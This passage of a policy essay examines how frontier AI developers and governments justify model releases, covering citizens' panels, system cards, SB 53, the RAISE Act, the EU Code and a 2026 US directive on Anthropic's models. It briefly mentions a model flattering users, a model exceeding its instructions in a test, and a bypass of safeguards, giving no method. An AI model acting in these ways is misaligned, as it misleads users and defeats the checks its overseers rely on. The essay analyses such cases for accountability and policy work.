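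Contestation favours people who are already organised. Cohen and Suzor acknowledge that companies also pay more attention to groups that bring in revenue. A banking trade association will object to a release more effectively than the scattered patients of rural clinics. That is a good reason to keep the panel, where a patient chosen by lot has the same vote as anyone else, and to let outside groups argue before it.

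A panel also needs protection from the company that created it, because a developer that can dissolve its panel the week before a launch has given up little power, whatever level of participation it claims. Cohen and Suzor recall that Google dismantled an AI ethics board after its employees objected to some of the members. Much of a similar board at Axon resigned when the company failed to consult it about a plan to develop taser-armed drones for schools.

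### Proposals for standing bodies

Several writers in 2026 proposed permanent institutions, which would be harder to ignore or dissolve than a single panel. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 Americans chosen at random for two-year terms. After a three-month briefing, they would select three constitutions for AI models from those submitted by companies, researchers and the public. A submission from the public would need 100,000 signatures. A developer that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three constitutions.

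The Council would not decide on releases, but it could choose risk limits in the same way. Choosing among finished proposals takes less expertise than writing one, and members who serve for two years could answer questions about a new model quickly. Because its rules would be tied to contracts, the Council would also have some power without a general law on AI. However, a developer could avoid the rules by giving up the contracts, and people outside the United States would have no vote. Members would also spend three months on a briefing prepared by government and industry experts, and might come to see the risks much as those experts do. NICE's Citizens Council is a precedent for such a standing body, though its advice was not binding.

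Landemore proposes a global process in which AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. Participants would then test and improve the resulting draft in online discussions, and citizens' assemblies in many countries would feed into a final global one. She accepts that the first stage could be unrepresentative, and that the models summarising the answers have their own values, which are often more extreme than the average person's. The final document would carry moral weight but no legal force, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It might help a panel decide what counts as a serious harm, but it would be too general to settle whether a particular model should go on sale.

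Austin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to fund a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would coordinate testing before deployment and the reporting of incidents. The companies say they modelled it on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that a federal agency supervises the brokers' body while nobody would supervise this one, and that the public has had no part in creating it. The authority would be much more directly involved in releases than any of the consultations so far. If the companies let a citizens' panel set the limits that the authority tests against, the public would have a say in whether a frontier model goes on sale for the first time.

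## Publishing the decision and its reasons

Even if a citizens' panel sets the limit on acceptable risk, the developer has to apply it to a particular model and explain to outsiders how it did so. The publicity condition requires the developer to publish its reasons as well as its decision. Developers mostly publish test results, and disclosure laws require little more.

### What to add to the test results

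Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model decides on trusted access. The developer's safety framework forbids general release of any model that breaks into more than 20 of 100 practice networks, unless safeguards stop 99 of every 100 misuse attempts. The first page of the model's system card could read as follows.

> The model broke into 30 of 100 practice networks, and our safeguards stopped 97% of attempts to misuse it. Our framework therefore rules out general release. We considered keeping the model inside the company or waiting three months for better safeguards. We chose to give it now to 40 organisations that maintain hospital software, because we think the early repairs are worth the added risk. We estimate the chance of a serious attack in those three months at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200. Our testers had only three weeks, so the chance could be higher. Two of our nine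 reviewers would have excluded partners that do not monitor how their staff use the model. The chief safety officer made this decision and will review it on 1 June.

Only the first sentence reports test results. The framework rules out general release but doesn't determine whether to offer trusted access or wait, so the company had to use its judgement there. Outsiders need to know which part of the decision came from the framework and which from judgement, so that they can challenge the framework if they think 20 networks is too generous a threshold, or the judgement if they would rather the company had waited.

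Once the developer names the options it rejected, people can ask why it didn't choose a safer one. The range for the risk helps them only if they also know whether the developer would make the same decision anywhere in that range. If it would have waited had it thought the risk was one in 200, it should say so, because its decision then depends on a lower estimate, which its own testers think may be too low.

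Companies rarely volunteer internal dissent, though it can be the most useful part of the reasons they publish. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI then disclosed that, before the launch, some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had gone ahead because its other tests and a trial with users looked good. If OpenAI had published the testers' doubts at the launch, users would have known what to watch for.

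Publishing every objection could make employees less willing to object, because a tester is easier to fire than a judge who writes a dissent. The developer can reduce this problem by publishing each argument and the number of people who made it, without their names.

The company should name the person who made the decision, since otherwise it can launch a model without anyone being responsible for the choice, even if everybody reviewed it. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a weaker measure, self-certification that the developer is complying with its own framework. In the example, an officer could truthfully certify that trusted access complied, but waiting three months would have complied too, so the certificate would not explain why the company chose trusted access.

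### A system card from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes one model that the company released in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

The first four sentences of the card's summary contain the decision and part of the reason, which is that some tasks in those fields are risky. They also include a precedent, Anthropic's release of earlier models of this class in two forms. Readers can use it to check whether the company is consistent, but it doesn't show that the same arrangement is safe enough for a more capable model. The four sentences contain no threshold, rejected option or disagreement, and the title page names the company but no person.

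A developer that wants to justify a release to the patients of a rural clinic should put a four-sentence statement like the invented one at the front, because those patients probably won't read further. Specialists will read on for the details it leaves out.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess the combined danger from its models and aren't tied to a single launch. This makes them better than system cards at showing risk that builds up over many releases. They can also cover models that only the company's staff use. But a report written on a fixed schedule may predate the model that people want explained.

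### What California requires

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in effect since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer has to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It also has to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and this report can be part of a system card. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else the developer did to follow its framework.

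None of this requires the developer to explain why it found the results acceptable. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. How much the report explains depends on the developer's framework. If the flaw-finding model's developer has published its thresholds of 20 networks and 99 attempts, readers can compare the results with them and work out most of the reason, but they can't do this if the developer has promised only to act "as appropriate".

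The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. If criminals directed the flaw-finding model step by step to attack a hospital, the attack would apparently fall outside the definition, although such attacks are the main reason for restricting the model.

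Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised annual totals of these incidents.

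### What New York and the European Union require

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The official text, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), copies California's publication duties almost word for word but requires the framework to describe the developer's practices "in detail".

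The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also consider further publication requirements. The office could perhaps use this power, without waiting for the legislature, to require developers to publish their reasons for each release.

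According to CSET, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A developer can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not listed, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show that they comply in another way.

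The Code comes much closer than either state law to requiring a justification. A signatory must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report before placing a model on the market, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. In it, the developer explains why the remaining risks are acceptable, what would make that reasoning fail, and how it decided to go ahead. Under a principle in the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the risk assessment should also cover the software that people may build the model into and the computing power available to run it. A developer that had tested the flaw-finding model only in a chat window would therefore have left out much of the risk.

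The public sees much less of this. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, signatories publish a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards, but only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Europe has the strongest requirement to give reasons, but developers owe them to a regulator rather than to the people exposed to the risks.

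| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Act in force; Code voluntary |
| Published | Framework and transparency report | Framework and transparency report | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary |
| For officials only | Internal-use summaries and incident reports | Internal-use summaries and incident reports | Full framework, full Model Report and incident reports |
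| When the report on a model is due | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment | Before the model goes on the market |
| Public reasons for the release | Not required | Not required | Not required in the summary |
| Other reasons required | For framework changes and redactions | For framework changes and redactions | For going ahead, in the report to the AI Office |

AI Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the EU could enforce these rules from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for older ones, under the timetable announced with the Code.

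### Whether Congress will override the states

Congress could still replace the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, published a narrower proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, which would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the draft would most affect laws like SB 53 and RAISE (*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026).

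The public would lose little information under that draft, because it would put very similar publication duties into federal law. It would also require regular checks by independent auditors, which neither state law does. The same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a different draft, which would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, though the next Congress can take up the same text.

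### When a developer withholds a model

Release triggers most of these duties. Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Cancelling the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra would not have required OpenAI to publish a transparency report. The company's public statements about the failed evaluations were voluntary.

Trusted access counts as deployment under SB 53 because the partners are third parties, but the law makes an exception if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Partners who repair their own software with a model like Mythos are plainly using it rather than testing it. A developer might still call them "testers" to avoid publishing a report, and the state would have to decide whether the label was accurate.

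A company that chooses to explain why it withheld a model still has to be truthful. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that said it was holding a model back because of a catastrophic risk, when the real reason was that it lacked the computing capacity to serve customers, could be breaking the law, so saying nothing would be legally safer.

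There is a case for treating the two decisions differently. A release usually exposes more people to risk, and a company that had to justify every abandoned product might hesitate to abandon one. Announcing an unreleased model's abilities could also alert thieves that it is worth stealing. These arguments are weaker when staff keep using the model. Under SB 53, a framework must already cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", so lawmakers recognised that this decision needs care, but they didn't require the developer to explain it publicly.

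A short notice would provide most of the missing information without a full system card. It could state what kind of risk led the developer to withhold the model, whether staff still use it and under what controls, and when the company will review the decision. If publishing even that would attract thieves, the developer could send the notice to the regulator first and publish it later. It would be better to require the notice when extensive internal use starts than when a launch is cancelled, because a company can avoid cancelling a launch by never setting a date for one.

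### Deciding what to redact

A developer might cut a passage because the information is dangerous, because competitors would profit from it, or because it makes the company look bad. Dangerous information is an information hazard, meaning it is true but could cause harm if published. Asking who would use the passage, and for what, helps to tell these reasons apart.

| Passage in the report on the flaw-finding model | Who would use it | What the developer can publish |
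|---|---|---|
| An unrepaired flaw in hospital software | Attackers | A hash now and the details after the repair |
| Requests that got past the safeguards | Attackers | The share that got past |
| The training method behind the model's skill | Competitors | A note that it has left out a training method |
| A test in which the model exceeded its instructions | People judging the release | The result |
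| Two reviewers' objections | People judging the release | The objections, without names |

Some passages are both embarrassing and slightly dangerous to publish. If the safeguards stop 97 of every 100 attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker will need about 33 attempts on average to get past them. The developer might want to hide the figure, but secrecy would mostly keep it from the people at risk, because attackers can estimate it by testing the safeguards and the hospital's patients can't.

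SB 53 allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for it permits. "Two paragraphs on an unrepaired flaw, which we will publish after the repair" would satisfy this better than "removed for security". The developer must also keep the full text for five years. New York's law has the same rule on redactions.

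SB 53 does not list embarrassment as a ground for redaction, but a company might call a failed test a trade secret. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would have let a developer cut a passage from a system card only if publishing it could endanger the public or make the model less safe or secure, so the law gives developers more room than one of the largest of them had asked for. The redaction rule also applies only to text that the developer removes from a document. Because SB 53 requires only summaries, a developer can write a vague one without redacting anything or having to explain what it left out.

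The reasons for a redaction can expire, as when everyone has repaired a flaw or competitors have learned a training method. A redaction should therefore come with a date or an event after which the developer will publish the passage or explain again why it can't.

### Giving different readers different amounts

A company can give a regulator the full report and publish only a summary, as under the EU's Code. This keeps dangerous details secret and lets officials ask questions that the company would not answer in public. But outsiders then have to trust that the regulator has read the report and would object if the reasons were bad. If the regulator says nothing, they can't tell whether it approved of the reasons or lacked the staff to review them.

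Confidential review by an outsider who reports publicly is better in this respect. The reviewer reads everything and can then publish an opinion, without revealing the details, on whether the hidden evidence supports the stated reasons and whether the developer had good grounds for each redaction. Evaluators embedded in some AI companies already do this kind of work.

The Great American AI Act draft would require large developers to undergo such reviews. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, federally licensed auditors would see unredacted material, though a developer could impose reasonable security rules. Their reports would have to list what they reviewed, their methods and any limits on the assessment. The limits are especially important because an auditor who saw only the successful tests could honestly report that every test succeeded. California's SB 813 is weaker. According to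 the California State Senate, it takes effect on 1 January and creates a voluntary framework for independent assessments, so a developer with something to hide can decline to take part.

Biologists learned in 2011–12 that these arrangements have to exist before anyone needs them. Two research groups had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. Officials considered giving the full papers to researchers with a legitimate need, but nobody found a workable way to do it in time. The board supported publication after reviewing revised versions in March 2012, and both papers appeared with their methods.

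### Reports that come too late

A developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing its report at the same time as it launches the model. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 at launch on 9 June, and a list of corrections two days later. Most fixed trivial errors, such as wrong labels on figures. But Anthropic also noted that the earlier text had described the initial version of one set of safeguards, so launch-day readers had relied on a description that soon needed updating. Publishing the list is good practice because it lets readers see what changed.

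Google was later still with Gemini 2.5 Pro, publishing its model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, about three weeks after releasing the model to the public in March 2025. Google said it had considered the model experimental. Under SB 53, that reason would probably not justify the delay today unless the company could show that the release was mainly for evaluation, because the law's definition of deployment makes no exception for previews.

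If a developer publishes its reasons on launch day, critics can still use them to help correct a hosted release, but not a release of weights. A developer that intends to publish weights should therefore give its reasons well before the release, perhaps by a month, and accept that competitors will learn its plans.

### Reports that are too long

The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was 319 pages long, which takes more than ten hours to read at two minutes a page. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, written by a reviewer who routinely reads such documents, admits that with a card this long you have to "skip over various things".

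Cutting the card to 20 pages would be a mistake, because specialists use the details to check the company's claims. But a long card does harm when the judgement is on page 212 and nothing on page one points to it. Readers may then assume that so much evidence must support the conclusion, as the residents did in Arnstein's Providence case. If the statement of reasons cites the pages that support each claim, a reader with half an hour can at least check the claim that matters most to them.

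### Reports that leave out the bad results

A developer can also mislead people with true results by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose it runs five independent tests on an unsafe model, each with a 60 per cent chance of giving a reassuring result. The chance that at least one result is reassuring is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99 per cent, while the chance that all five are is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. If the developer reports only the best result, readers will nearly always see a reassuring one.

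Meta did something similar when it launched Llama 4 in April 2025, though the evidence concerned quality rather than safety. It advertised a high score for its Maverick model on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. Meta had labelled the high-scoring version experimental, but many readers missed this, and LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer.

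SB 53 limits selective reporting by requiring large developers to summarise the results of every catastrophic risk assessment they conduct under their frameworks. A developer can still run extra tests outside its framework and mention only the ones it likes, as long as the report isn't misleading. The best remedy is for developers to publish the list of tests before running them, so that outsiders can see which results are missing and ask for them.

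## When a government restricts or clears a model

Most of the new duties to publish information about a release fall on developers. A government that makes the decision for them can avoid nearly all of these duties, even though the demand for public reasons was first applied to states, which can force people to obey. In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market with a private letter. By August it had finished a framework for reviewing new models, but it declined to publish the framework.

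### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand and received its approval.

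The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that on Friday 12 June, after Amazon's chief executive spoke to the Treasury Secretary, the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, "wherever located" (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026). The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

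The directive did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had earlier led White House AI policy, gave the administration's side the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the government had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed it. Sacks considered the flaw serious and compared what it unlocked to a working cyber weapon.

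Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company described the bypass as narrow and the software flaws it exposed as minor. It argued that nearly all new releases would stop if the government held every developer to the same standard.

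Anthropic later ran its own comparison and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models already on sale could match what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. If that is right, restricting Fable 5 alone protected almost nobody. But Anthropic had the most to gain from this result, and the government did not publish any tests of its own. In IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, asked for independent testing instead of companies' blog posts.

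### How the controls ended

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which allowed lawyers to examine its legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that basis novel and uncertain. Lutnick had cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the ban covered foreigners of every nationality. He had not explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It was also unclear whether answering a foreigner's question over the internet counts as an export, since the user never sees the model's weights or code.

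On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the ban, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex and to its foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that he wrote that the department had assessed the risk of diversion and that appropriate safeguards were in place, but kept the right to change the licence requirements again. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

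In exchange, Anthropic promised to search for and address security risks, contribute to standards for later models, and tell officials about malicious use (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). It also trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time, though the safeguard also blocked harmless requests more often. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If the person close to the company was right about the first approval, the government approved Fable 5, restricted it and approved it again within about a month, without publishing technical grounds for any of these decisions.

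OpenAI's case left even less of a public record. On 26 June, the company released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the rollout. The government issued no public order, so lawyers had nothing to examine.

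### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had signed an order on frontier models ten days before the directive. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would use them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

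The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner received the model, and then choose those partners together with the government. General release might come later still.

Under one of its clauses, the section on this framework does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. But the clause limits only that section, and ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under export law. A developer that had watched Anthropic lose its two best models in 90 minutes might not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

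The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and warns that the review could miss risks if major developers do not take part or the time is too short. The benchmarks also test only cyber capabilities, so a model with the same failings as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled because of how the model behaved, could fall below the threshold. If officials find a serious problem on day 29, the order gives them no power to refuse the release and no procedure for approving it, so the framework would have to specify what happens next.

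### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but declined to describe it. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the administration planned to give details only to participating companies and held meetings with industry to go over them. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the framework as covering models whose code is not public. If so, it apparently leaves out models with downloadable weights, the only kind that nobody can withdraw after release.

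On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, asked four agencies for records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request documents from federal agencies. It wanted the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participants, but not the classified benchmarks. Having received no records, it sued on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that disclosure at the usual speed would be useless because new models were already passing through the review. California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without knowing what the federal government required.

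The organisation narrowed its request in mid-September. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, replying for all four agencies, withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the records using the government's index.

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
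| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling developers which partners the government had cleared, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers classified national security information, and the government claimed that disclosure could cause grave damage. Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps secret, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, and exemption 5 protects internal deliberations, legal advice and the president's communications. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused to release the information despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

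The claim of classification seems to conflict with what the official told reporters in August. The official may have been wrong, or the government may have classified the framework afterwards. The rules on classification have allowed this even after someone requests a document, if a senior official approves it. Either way, the government had already gone over the framework with a group of private companies.

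Exemption 5 looks like a weak ground for withholding a finished framework. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that agencies cannot use the protection for internal deliberations to hide the rules they apply. The protection for presidential communications is broader, but in 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because the government had circulated it widely as policy. A judge who accepts that the framework is properly classified would not need to decide whether Exemption 5 applies.

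The index also gives reason to doubt the legal basis. The government offered only one record on its authority for the framework, a draft from before the president signed the June order. The messages about partners begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules for it.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by 6 November. The requester had waited 12 weeks for a refusal, which came only after a lawsuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that simple requests to the Department of Education took even longer, an average of 171 days. Developers release new models at much shorter intervals.

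### The two episodes against the four conditions

Neither episode meets the publicity condition in accountability for reasonableness. The public learned of the June directive from Anthropic's announcement and read the letter when Bloomberg published it. The secrecy of the government's framework is the more serious failure because the framework applies to one model after another. Daniels wanted outsiders to be able to check later decisions against earlier ones, but they cannot do this for decisions made under the framework. Urgency does not justify keeping it secret months after officials finished writing it.

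National security is a relevant reason, which even an Anthropic customer in France could accept as bearing on the decision, but the evidence doesn't settle whether it was the real reason. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put it on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that the Secretary of Defense celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. But the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later, which fits a general worry about cyber capabilities better than a grudge against Anthropic. If the Commerce Department had published a criterion in advance, outsiders could have checked whether Fable 5 met it and other models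 did not.

The government changed its decision twice in 18 days, faster than most appeals, but it did so in private talks with Anthropic. The many other people who had lost access had no part in those talks. Legion LegalTech, an American firm that had built its product on Fable 5, had to sue. It filed on 23 June, arguing that the directive went beyond export law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that the firm asked a judge to cancel the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later. If officials reject a hospital as a trusted partner under the framework, it has no published criteria to cite in challenging the decision, and the June order gives it no enforceable right.

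The last condition, regulation, requires someone to check that the government meets the other three. Some members of Congress tried to do this six days after the directive, when they wrote to Lutnick with questions about what it meant for other AI developers (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Congress can investigate and pass laws, but a letter from a few members does not oblige a department to justify itself. Protect Democracy's lawsuit could force the government to release documents, but the judge in that case cannot rule on whether officials were right to clear or restrict a model.

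Meeting all four conditions would still not have made the directive proportionate. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Martijn Rasser (2026) argues that the United States has neither a trusted process for evaluating models nor proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. For example, the government could have given Anthropic a week to repair the safeguard while monitoring for attempts to use the bypass. According to Sacks, Anthropic had refused to make any repair, so officials may have thought this would fail. But a power to order the repair and fine Anthropic for refusing would have been much less disruptive than a worldwide shutdown.

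### Which parts the government could publish

The government has a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. If it published its exact benchmarks, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn what officials think models can do. A list of partners would show thieves which organisations hold a powerful model. Companies might share less with the government if their customer lists could become public. Officials also sometimes have to act before they can finish an explanation, especially if someone is already using a bypass.

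These arguments support withholding particular facts, and they differ in strength from one part of the file to another.

| Part | Danger in publishing it | What the government could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None | The statutes and the legal argument |
| Criteria for review | Exact tasks and thresholds help people evade the tests | The kinds of risk tested and who decides |
| Criteria for partners | Little | The full criteria, such as who maintains essential software |
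| List of partners | It identifies targets and customers | Numbers by sector, and the names of partners who agree |
| Outcome | It hints at what a model can do | The decision, the type of concern and a review date |
| A working bypass | Attackers could copy it | Nothing until the developer has fixed it |

The legal basis is the easiest part to publish, because it consists of laws that are already public and citing them would not help an attacker. By Anthropic's account, the letter that Bloomberg published contained no specific details of the security concern, so the Commerce Department could have published it on 12 June without revealing the bypass. Readers would then have seen, four days earlier, the mismatch between the military-intelligence rule and a ban on all foreigners.

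Whether to publish the names of cleared organizations is a harder question. Anthropic itself had announced large Glasswing partners such as Apple and Microsoft, so publishing a partner's name isn't always dangerous, but a small water company might reasonably want to stay off the list. Anonymous totals would still address the main suspicion. If the government reported that it had cleared 40 banks and no rural hospitals, people could ask why without knowing which banks.

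Governments should probably publish the outcome soon after each decision, because users need to know what to do. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggested in June that the Commerce Department could end the speculation about its motives by explaining the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other models might face the same restrictions. A paragraph on each would have been enough, and none needed to describe the bypass.

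### The duty to give reasons in American law

American agencies ordinarily have to explain their decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency making a binding rule must usually publish a proposal, take comments and state the basis for the final version. If it denies someone's application, it must usually explain why, at least briefly. Courts can strike down a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and they judge it by the reasons the agency gave at the time, not by reasons its lawyers think of later.

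In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court ruled against a car safety agency that had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had concluded that the automatic belts would save few lives because drivers could detach them. The Court objected that the agency had not explained why it did not require airbags instead. If the same duty had applied in June, Commerce would have had to explain why it restricted all foreigners when it was worried about military intelligence in certain countries.

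Congress exempted export controls from most of that Act. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 removes the notice-and-comment requirements and the ordinary right to challenge a decision as arbitrary. A court can still hear a claim that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it, as Lawfare notes in an analysis of chip exports. A judge could therefore review whether the department had the power to restrict Fable 5, but probably not whether the restriction was sensible, which is why the scope of the word "export" mattered so much to Legion's case.

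The exemption makes sense for the letters it was mostly used for. The department can confidentially tell a chipmaker that it now needs a licence to sell to a particular Chinese buyer, whereas a public notice would warn the buyer. In June, everyone with an account found out within hours that they had lost access, so keeping the letter secret had no such benefit.

The 2018 law does not exempt the department from the Freedom of Information Act, though it protects much of the information companies submit about exports. People can therefore request documents about a restriction more easily than they can challenge the reasoning in them.

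The August framework avoids judicial review in a different way. The president is not an agency under the 1946 Act, so nobody can use the Act to challenge the June order itself. Courts also generally review only final decisions with legal consequences, and the government can argue that a voluntary review has none. If a developer withheld a model from an organisation on officials' advice, the choice would then appear to be the developer's own.

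### The duty to give reasons in European law

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict the availability of a general-purpose model on the European market, or to withdraw or recall it. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concerns that the model poses a systemic risk in the EU, the Commission can also require the developer to reduce that risk. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

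The Commission must state the exact grounds for such a measure and tell the developer how to challenge it. Before acting, it must normally give the developer at least ten working days to be heard. It may skip this in an emergency, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. It can also begin with a structured dialogue and, if the developer offers commitments, make them legally binding. The developer can take the Commission to the EU's courts.

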